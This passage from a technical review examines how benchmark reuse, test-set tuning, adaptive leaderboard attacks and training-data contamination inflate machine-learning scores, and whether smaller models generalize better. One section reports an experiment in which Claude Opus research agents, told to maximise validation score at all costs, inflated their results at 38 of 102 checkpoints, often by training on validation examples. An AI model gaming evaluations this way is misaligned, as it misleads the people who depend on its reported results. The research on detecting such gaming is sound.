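Luck can create a gap between two models' scores only through images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models are equally accurate, the gap between their scores on $n$ images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15/n}$ at the observed level of agreement, compared with $\sqrt{0.38/n}$ if their mistakes were independent. Because the models make similar mistakes, luck adds a little over a third less to a winner's lead.

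Mania and colleagues also use similarity to improve the guarantee for models fixed in advance. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a careful version of the standard calculation shows that, with 95% probability, the scores of 257,397 models are all within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many models, which is a modest gain because the error depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. Similarity could help more when models depend on earlier scores. If all the models that might arise are similar enough, the possible error grows with the fourth root of $k$ instead of the square root. However, Mania and colleagues do not show that real research meets this condition.

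### Tuning directly on the test set

Many developers tune on the same data they use to report results. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, tests the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best on the validation images, which researchers commonly use as the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much this tuning inflates the reported results.

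The study used five benchmarks and eight architectures for each. Each run drew a new training set and split the remaining examples equally into a validation set and a test set. It then trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings and selected the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy. The inflation is the difference between these two models' test accuracies. With 30 runs per architecture on each benchmark, the study trained 36,000 models.

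The next table gives the inflation averaged over the eight architectures. The last column is the standard error of a single test score, calculated from the average accuracy and the test set size. Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on the language tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and trained models from scratch for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pretrained models | Test examples | Inflation (points) | Standard error (points) |
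|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another) | yes | 509 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | no | 736 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same) | yes | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical) | yes | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Choosing among 30 models inflated the score by about half to one standard error. If all 30 had been equally good and had made independent mistakes, the inflation would have been about two standard errors. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the score was not inflated, usually because the same model scored highest on both sets.

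Wenzel and colleagues speculated that large pretrained models run little risk of overfitting the downstream test set. In these experiments, pretraining gave no obvious protection. The pretrained models on MRPC had slightly more inflation than the small networks on MNIST-1D, with almost the same number of test examples. The risk of overfitting was small where the test set was large.

Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed their ranking. The average ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two, one pair of nearly equal neighbours swapped places. But these averages cover 30 runs, and most developers have only one. Within a single run, tuning on the test set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures on average. That is still fewer pairs than changed order between two ordinary runs that both used validation data.

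A comparison of architectures is unfair if only one of them is tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues tuned one architecture at a time on the test set and the others on validation data. The architecture tuned on the test set moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases.

The settings in this study were random, so no model depended on an earlier score. The results therefore test the risk described by the formula for fixed models, not the one that the majority-vote attack exploits. Fregonara and colleagues warn that searches guided by earlier results, including manual tuning, could overfit more.

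### Research agents and short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues studied such a search by giving AI agents, each an instance of the language model Claude Opus, a training program to improve. For up to several hundred rounds, each agent changed the program, trained a model and used its validation score to decide what to try next. On all eight tasks, which included image classification, language modelling and predicting people's income, validation scores stayed close to scores on a holdout set that the agents never saw. This is direct evidence that repeated, adaptive use of a validation set need not cause much overfitting, at least with the 5,000 or more validation examples in each of these tasks.

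Bertran and colleagues suspected that successful strategies overfit little because they are simple to describe. To test this, a second agent summarised each improved strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt, without access to the validation set or the original code. For 38 of 41 strategies, its score was within 5% of the original or better. One strategy for a language model had about 30 non-default choices and still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, the prompt left out the batch size and other details, and performance fell sharply.

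The connection with overfitting is the formula for fixed models. A prompt of up to $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can take at most $V^{B+1}$ forms, so the third agent's model is one of a limited number that the validation set could have led to. Putting this number in place of $k$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points, which is far too large to be useful. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The evidence that the prompts contain little information about the validation set therefore comes from the experiment rather than the bound.

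A second experiment, which used a stricter version of the Ladder, gave a much better guarantee. Agents learned only whether each model they submitted had beaten the previous best. Their models matched or slightly beat those of agents that had received full scores when tested on the holdout set. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues could guarantee the classification accuracies to within about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

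Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. A fresh agent given a 128-token description failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38 of these cases and in only six of the other 64. The test is therefore good at detecting blatant cheating. It might miss milder inflation, because many of these agents trained on the validation examples, which is closer to contamination than to choosing among models by their scores.

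### Leaderboards with many winners

The Ladder works because a single ranking seldom has a new leader. But many benchmarks report results on several tasks. Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. If the tasks are weighted equally, the third model does not improve on the second, so the Ladder would not reveal its score. But the third model is the best one for users who care only about the second task, and a leaderboard for them has to include its score.

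In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) work out how large a test set must be to keep the best scores accurate when users may weight the criteria as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with $\ln k$. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\ln k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, as in the worst case without a Ladder.

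Allouah and Duchi then ran an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They took two models with complementary strengths and generated thousands of random rules for deciding which model answers each question. As in Blum and Hardt's attack, the final submission was a majority vote of the rules that had looked good from the feedback. They compared feedback that revealed a new overall score only when a rule set a record with feedback that revealed a rule's score on every task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one.

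The score gap in each trial is the largest difference at any point in the attack between the published best overall score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap across 250 trials. A false win means the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused questions | Score gap, overall / by task (points) | False wins, overall / by task |
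|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 / 6.4 | 56% / 93% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 / 10.5 | 76% / 88% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 / 4.6 | 1% / 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 / 11.9 | 61% / 100% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and no final entry ranked first on the held-out questions. Few developers would do this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work causes similar errors. Still, their results weaken one reason for trusting reused benchmarks. Benchmarks for distribution shift often list accuracy separately for each hospital, camera location or image style, which gives developers the same kind of detailed feedback.

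### Small sets of shifted data

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from test sets with thousands of examples, while a developer may have only a few hundred labelled images from a new domain. With 400 images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2 points. If choosing the best of 30 models inflates its score by half to one standard error, as in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, that score will be 1 to 2 points too high. In DomainBed, no training method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any one selection rule, so inflation of this size could easily create an apparent improvement.

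The true error may be larger, because one configuration's lead over another also varies from site to site. Suppose that lead varied as much as it did between cars in Zaveri's SVIRO results. If we tested 30 equally good configurations on three sites and picked the one that scored best, it could score up to about 1.4 points higher on those sites, on average, than on new ones. This would be true even with unlimited photographs from the three sites.

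Similarity between models may also protect less against overfitting under a shift. On Camelyon17, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, so their predictions must have differed on many images. But such large differences in accuracy also make selection more worthwhile, because the model that scores best on the shifted data is more likely to be better and not to have scored highest by chance.

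Fregonara and colleagues ran a small test on shifted images, choosing among their CIFAR-10 models using the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images. The chosen models averaged 86.55% on that set, compared with 86.16% for models chosen on ordinary validation images. The gain of about 0.4 points is roughly half a standard error, and the ratio was similar on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Chance could therefore explain the entire gain, although confirming this would require another sample of the same kind.

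Selecting on the target shift can also bring real improvement. Oracle validation, which does this, beat pooled validation by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, probably too large a gap to be luck alone. If the developer will use the model only at the sites that supplied the labels, selecting it on data from those sites makes sense, and the reported accuracy needs correcting only for luck. But that accuracy no longer estimates how well the method handles an unforeseen shift. An extreme case is the program that beat published methods on VQA-CP without looking at the pictures.

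An ecologist with labelled photographs from 30 new sites could avoid both problems by choosing a model on 15 of them and reporting its accuracy on the other 15. The split has to be by site, because a model chosen on the first 15 sites would still have an advantage on new photographs from them, even though it could no longer benefit from luck with particular images. Estimates from 15 sites are less precise than estimates from all 30, so the choice of model becomes somewhat less reliable. After reporting the result, the ecologist could still use all 30 sites to choose a model for actual use, as long as the published accuracy is attributed only to the model on which it was measured.

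## Test data that pretraining has already seen

Holding out some sites to measure a model's accuracy works only if the model has not been trained on data from them. A developer who starts from a pretrained model can rarely be sure of this, because many archives of labelled photographs are public and the pretraining data may already include pictures from the held-out sites.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into a language model's training data: copies of the benchmark's files; blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions; question-and-answer collections used for later training; and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Many new benchmarks also contain old questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about two in five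 reused items from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check it for test questions. Olmo 3, an open language model, is an exception. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched its data for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

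### Copies, near copies and look-alikes

A model that has trained on an exact copy of a question and its answer may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Developers with access to the training data can search it for long strings from the test, such as 13 consecutive words. Testers without that access have to rely on the model's behaviour, such as whether it assigns unusually high probability to the test text, completes a question from its first half, or guesses a wrong answer option that the tester has hidden. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable.

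A near copy of a test item poses the same problem in different words, so a model that learns to solve the copy can also solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for near copies using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. They compared test items with all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

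Near copies can also raise scores on questions that nobody copied. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Reserving half of a benchmark's questions does little to prevent inflated scores if the training data contains near copies of the other half. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, but the model scored close to chance on those, so they were a weak test of whether its reasoning had improved more generally.

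In a more realistic experiment, near copies of test items made up 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. All three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half of the test set than they did after clean training. That proportion of near copies may be unrealistically high for many benchmarks, because Spiesberger and colleagues based it on MBPP, whose simple exercises are common on the web. They found no near copies of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

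Developers can also train on look-alikes, which are new problems written in the style of a test. The model then knows the type of question, so its score overstates how well it would do on other work. Searching the training data for copies of the test won't detect this, but the score may drop when someone changes the test slightly. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested two coding agents on 89 existing tasks and on versions with different requirements or starting code. Success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Training on look-alikes could explain these drops, but the agents might instead have trained on the original tasks, or the changed tasks might be harder.

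Finding a copy in the training data also doesn't show how much it raised the score. Singh (2026) measured this in *LeakScale* with 2,048 invented coding tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, so a test that only paraphrases old questions may miss contamination. The size of the gain depends on the model and the training settings, so developers can't use these figures to correct other scores.

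### Base models that recite the test

The clearest recent evidence of exact copying comes from Qin and colleagues' study of 20 benchmarks, published in November 2026. They tested four base models, language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a test question. The researchers let the models continue past their answers, and some wrote out other questions from the same test.

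The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases, and they excluded anything already in the prompt. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a Python programming test, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four in order with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

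Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores from ordinary test runs, counting every leaked item as wrong. The table gives the share of items leaked on four benchmarks and the average score over all 20, in per cent.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
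| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last and MiMo from second to third, while Hy3 rose from third to first and DeepSeek from fourth to second.

The leakage is hard to dispute, but the new ranking does not measure ability, because counting leaked items as wrong also removes credit for questions that a model could have solved anyway. An alternative is to score only the items that a model did not reproduce. By this measure, calculated from the published figures, ERNIE gets about 86% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, still slightly ahead of the other three models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gets about 76% of the leaked items right but only 50% of the rest, so its lead disappears. The remaining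 items may have leaked too, since a model may have been trained on a question that it cannot recite.

The strict matching rule can miss leaked items and can also count items that were not leaked. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but the rule counts only 6.1% of the items as leaked. In WinoGrande, sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can produce one from the other without having seen it. Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them, and these deductions account for over a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

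### Newly written tests

An older way to look for contamination is to write a new version of a known test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems of the same kind, which people wrote without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models dropped, as did Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

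Harder questions probably did not cause these drops. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 of the new problems and 4.07 of the old ones. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. The difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling error could explain a small drop, but not a consistent pattern across a family of models.

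Exact copying was probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned higher probability to the old questions tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned them fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned from reasoning examples related to the test, and that other developers may have trained on similar problems or selected model versions by their GSM8K scores. The Llemma models hardly dropped, even though their developers had found a few of the questions in the training data. Phi-2 had a large drop of 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not only memorised answers.

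ArxivRollBench automates the writing of new tests. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate questions every six months from newly posted research papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose sentences to fill gaps, or choose the passage that comes next. The researchers use each set once, then publish it and retire it. For a public benchmark with score $p$ and a new test in the same field with score $c$, they measure overestimation as

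$$2\,\frac{p-c}{p+c}$$

and average this over pairs of tests, with a similar term for tests that have no partner. Equal scores give 0, and a public score three times the new one gives 1. The Qwen and Phi models had the highest values, some of them above 1.

These values are weak evidence of contamination because the public and new tests have different formats. Qwen3-14B answered only about 5% of the sentence-ordering questions correctly, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered about 30% correctly. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so the larger model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which is very short for a model that reasons before answering. If a model scores 5% on the new test, any public score above 15% counts as overestimation greater than 1. The new tests may be more useful for ranking models,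 since their rankings had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

### Image benchmarks that overlap with pretraining

Pretraining can help an image model on a supposedly unseen domain even if none of the test images were in the pretraining data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, call this test-data information leakage. It is broader than contamination, because similar images and labels in the pretraining data are enough to cause it.

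One study compared retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet model with fine-tuning the whole network. Retraining the last layer relies more on what the model learned from ImageNet, while full fine-tuning makes more use of the new training domains. On OfficeHome, the last-layer method had higher average accuracy on the unseen domain, 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, it was slightly better when the unseen domain was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but much worse when it was sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). It generally did best on domains that resembled ImageNet, which suggests that much of the accuracy there came from pretraining. Full fine-tuning may also have damaged useful features, so the comparison does not measure how much information leaked.

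Yu and colleagues recommend starting from models pretrained without labels, or training from scratch. With one label-free pretraining method, full fine-tuning on OfficeHome was more accurate than retraining the last layer, but still reached only 57.3%. A benchmark run this way is a cleaner test of learning from the training domains, but on weaker models than a developer would normally use.

The problem is greater for CLIP, whose pretraining images come from across the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on artistic renditions than models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. This is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to art came largely from the art in its pretraining data.

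*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks lie close together by a measure of how unusual images are. CLIP also does well on these benchmarks without fine-tuning. Son and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Performance fell as datasets became less like ImageNet. Its correlation with distance from ImageNet was −0.76 when distance was measured using both images and class names, −0.61 using class names alone, and only −0.10 using images alone. Unfamiliar classes therefore seem to have mattered more than unfamiliar styles.

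Son and colleagues also trained CLIP to forget the DomainNet images. Existing fine-tuning methods then did worse on the datasets least like ImageNet, which fits the idea that these methods depend on earlier exposure. But forgetting also lowered average accuracy on the 33 datasets from 51.1% to 45.5% before fine-tuning on ImageNet, so general damage to the model could explain part of the result.

### Why exposure weakens a prediction

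A shifted test set can be out of distribution for fine-tuning but in distribution for pretraining. If an ecologist's validation sites appear in a model's pretraining data but the next site they study does not, the model may be less accurate there than at the validation sites.

The earlier model of shared robustness gives a sense of the possible effect. With a shared component of 4 points and a shift-specific component of 3 points, it gave a correlation of 0.64. Suppose that pretraining exposure also raises held-out accuracy by an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to the other components. The correlation with a new target that pretraining did not cover falls to

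$$\frac{4^2}{\sqrt{(4^2+3^2+5^2)(4^2+3^2)}} \approx 0.45$$

If the same exposure also raises scores on a benchmark's target data, the correlation on the benchmark rises to 0.82. Held-out data would then look like a better predictor of performance on a new shift than they are. If the exposure raised every model's score equally, the correlation would stay at 0.64.

This is a reason to be cautious about applying Wenzel and colleagues' results to models trained on the web. They used models pretrained on ImageNet, which overlaps with the photographic domains in their study but much less with the sketches and clip art.

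### Private, fresh and dated tests

A private test set keeps its questions out of training data, but outsiders can't inspect the questions or reproduce the scores. The questions may also leak during use. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies that run them. The researchers held back a few extra problems in case of a leak and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

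Writing new questions takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues kept only 1,205 of their 2,108 initial problems after checking the answers and matching the new set to the old one. Generating questions automatically takes less work, but ArxivRollBench shows how an unfamiliar format can distort the comparison. Once published, either kind of test can end up in the training data of later models.

Another approach is to use only items created after a model's training data ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which Singh lists among the fresh benchmarks, keep adding recent questions. This approach requires a reliable end date for the training data, and scores from different periods are hard to compare if the questions change in difficulty. A recent question can also be a near copy of an old one.

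Searching the training data is practical when the collection is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Pretraining collections are much larger, and Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They recommend also reporting results on a related control test, because a gain on the benchmark but not the control suggests that the model has learned something specific to the benchmark.

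Dated items are easier to obtain for camera traps, because the cameras record the time of each picture. An ecologist can validate a model on photographs taken after its release, which cannot have been in its training data. The photographs should still come from new sites, where the backgrounds are unfamiliar to the model.

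## Whether smaller or more constrained models generalise better

A model that specialises to its fine-tuning data may do well at ten familiar camera sites and badly at the next one. An obvious precaution is to give the model less room to specialise. Wenzel and colleagues advise against this. After speculating that overfitting is a minimal risk, they add that reducing a model's capacity does not seem a good way to improve OOD accuracy. But a developer can hold a model back in several ways, and the case for each is different:

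- *Fewer parameters.* A small model can't memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, so it may have to learn features that work for every example.
- *Less pretraining.* A pretrained model has already learned to recognise things such as grass, and these may mislead it on a new task.
- *Less freedom during fine-tuning.* The pretrained features may already suit many settings, and adjusting them to fit a small training set could damage them.

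When a developer retrains only the last layer of a very large, extensively pretrained network, the retraining is constrained, but the network's size and the amount of pretraining are not.

### The work that Wenzel and colleagues cite

Wenzel and colleagues cite only one work for the strategy they reject, *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and it does not recommend smaller models. Yue, Zhang and colleagues studied models that must learn five new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. They compared ResNet-10 with WRN-28-10, a deeper and wider network pretrained on the same images. With five examples per class from a reduced version of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 79.8% accuracy on the larger network's features and 76.4% on the smaller one's. But the smaller network did better on test images unlike the training examples.

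Yue and colleagues blame pretrained knowledge. If the few dogs in the training examples mostly stand on yellow grass, a model may call a lion on yellow grass a dog. A stronger network is more easily misled because it recognises grass more reliably than a weaker one but is no more familiar with the new animals.

Their evidence for the reversal may have a weakness. They used a pretrained network's outputs to measure how unlike the training examples an image was. If they did this separately for each network, the two networks were tested on different sets of "unlike" images, and the larger network's set may have been harder.

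Their remedy is a causal adjustment. They treat the pretrained knowledge $D$ as a confounder, something that influences both an image's features $X$ and the predicted label $Y$. Instead of the ordinary probability of a label given the features, they estimate

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_d P(Y \mid X=x,\, D=d,\, C=g(x,d))\,P(D=d)$$

where each $d$ is one part of the pretrained knowledge and $C$ describes the image in terms of that part. In one version, they divide ResNet-10's 512 features into eight blocks of 64, predict the label from each block and average the predictions. A block that responds mainly to grass then supplies only an eighth of the answer. A fuller version raised the larger network's accuracy from 79.8% to 81.0% with five examples per class, and from 60.7% to 64.1% with one.

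Yue and colleagues got their best results with the larger network. It also outperformed the smaller network on images of every difficulty with meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks before the real one. On bird species recognition, a test with a larger shift, a linear classifier using the larger network's features beat one using the smaller network's by 3.3 points with five examples per class and 0.6 points with one.

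Elsewhere, Wenzel and colleagues cite the same work as arguing that extensive pretraining can harm robustness. This is closer to what Yue and colleagues wrote, but they compared networks of different sizes rather than different amounts of pretraining data. Their adjustment also helped less on a benchmark with many more pretraining images, perhaps because broader pretraining had already reduced the problem.

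### Architecture and number of parameters

Wenzel and colleagues' own evidence on architectures is in the next table, which gives the average error of each architecture in per cent. They used the ID validation data to choose how to vary the training images.

| Architecture | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 |
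| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| gMLP | 14.0 | 41.3 |
| ResMLP | 13.4 | 41.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2 | 42.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 |

The architectures rank almost the same on ID and OOD data. DeiT's lead over DenseNet-169 grows from 4.4 points on ID data to 7.9 points on OOD data, so the model that performed best on the fine-tuning distribution shows no sign of having specialised to it. But the table does not isolate the effect of size, because the networks' pretraining also differed. DeiT is essentially a ViT with a different training recipe, so the recipe may explain its lead over ViT-B.

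A better test compares different sizes of the same architecture. Naganuma and colleagues did this with 100 models of between 3 million and 600 million parameters. In almost every family, the larger versions had higher OOD accuracy, and OOD error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. With ordinary training, their best large ViT reached 87.4% accuracy on the unseen art images of OfficeHome, while a ResNet-50 reached 62.7%, or 64.7% with the best specialised training method. The ViT was also pretrained on more data, so size does not explain the whole difference.

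Size is less informative when models come from different families. In Boglioni and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the largest OPT and OLMo2 language models were about the same size and had similar ID accuracies, yet each was far more accurate than the other on some of the shifted test sets.

### When a large model memorises the exceptions

The best case for fewer parameters comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which measured error on the group of examples where a model did worst. In the Waterbirds images, for example, this group was waterbirds on land, which are rare in training. A model with high error on this group would do badly at a site where such birds were common.

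Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups extra weight, so that all groups counted equally in training. They then increased the size of the models until they could fit every training example. Average test error fell, but worst-group error rose:

| Task | Smaller model's worst-group error | Larger models' worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | at least 42.4% |

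Their simulation helps explain why. It has 3,000 training examples, 100 core features that depend on the true label and 100 spurious features that depend on something else, such as the background. The spurious features match the label in 90% of examples. Each core feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a variance of 100. Their sum has a mean of +100 or −100 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. The spurious features have a variance of only 1, so their sum identifies the background almost perfectly.

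A model that relies on the core features gets about 480 training examples wrong, while one that relies on the background gets 300 wrong. A large model can memorise either set of exceptions and reach zero training error. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards solutions that need less memorising, which here means using the background. Giving the rare groups extra weight does not prevent this, because a model that fits every example has no errors left to weight. The weights matter a great deal for a small model that can't memorise, because relying on the background would give it a weighted error of 50%, compared with 16% for the core features.

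By this count, the background is the easier solution only if it matches the label in more than about 84% of examples. The simulations fit the general pattern, since the largest models had the lowest worst-group error when the background matched the label only half the time, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise.

When the background misleads a model, balancing the training data can help, as can shrinking the model. Sagawa and colleagues also discarded most of the common examples until the groups were balanced. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the original, did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. An ecologist who knows the species and camera for each photograph could balance the training set in the same way, but this would leave many photographs unused.

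*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who don't know the groups and so can't reweight or balance them. In its experiments with ordinary training, larger models never had clearly higher worst-group error, and pretrained models often improved with size. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for a ResNet-152 than for a ResNet-18. Larger BERT language models also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI, a language task in which negative words are a misleading clue. Size made little difference for pretrained models on photographs of faces, or for models trained from scratch.

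These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group error at every model size. The two teams also enlarged their models in different ways. In their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues added more random combinations of the features from one fixed ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues replaced the pretrained network itself, which may have supplied better core features. A developer's choice between a small and a large pretrained network is closer to Pham and colleagues' experiment.

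### Whether pretraining can go too far

Pretraining on more data generally helped in Naganuma and colleagues' experiments, even when the architecture stayed the same. But a final stage of pretraining on a narrower dataset may remove some of the benefit of a broad one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) compared models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, with models that had then trained further on the usual 1,000. The highest effective robustness that the models reached while learning CIFAR-10 was about one point lower after this extra stage. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, so this result does not establish that the further-trained models had lower OOD accuracy.

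A model pretrained on more data can also do worse when that data suits the task less well. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained models on small subsets of the iWildCam camera-trap data and the Camelyon17 tissue slides. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using DINO, was more accurate on both ID and OOD data than CLIP, which was pretrained on about 400 million image-text pairs. It was also more accurate than a ViT pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k. The models differed in pretraining method as well as data, so the result supports comparing pretrained models on the actual task but is not evidence that less data would have improved any of them.

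### How fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares, on ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning with training only the last layer, or head, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. It also tests training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

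| Test data | Whole network | Head only | Head first, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID data, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL, CIFAR-10 classes from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal in each class | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
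| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| All ten shifts, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Compared with training only the head, full fine-tuning gained about two points on ID data and lost seven on OOD data. This specialisation to the fine-tuning distribution is direct evidence against treating the risk as minimal. Most of the loss, however, came from DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, one of artistic renditions and one of images that an earlier model had misclassified. On the other seven shifts, training only the head was better by an average of 1.2 points.

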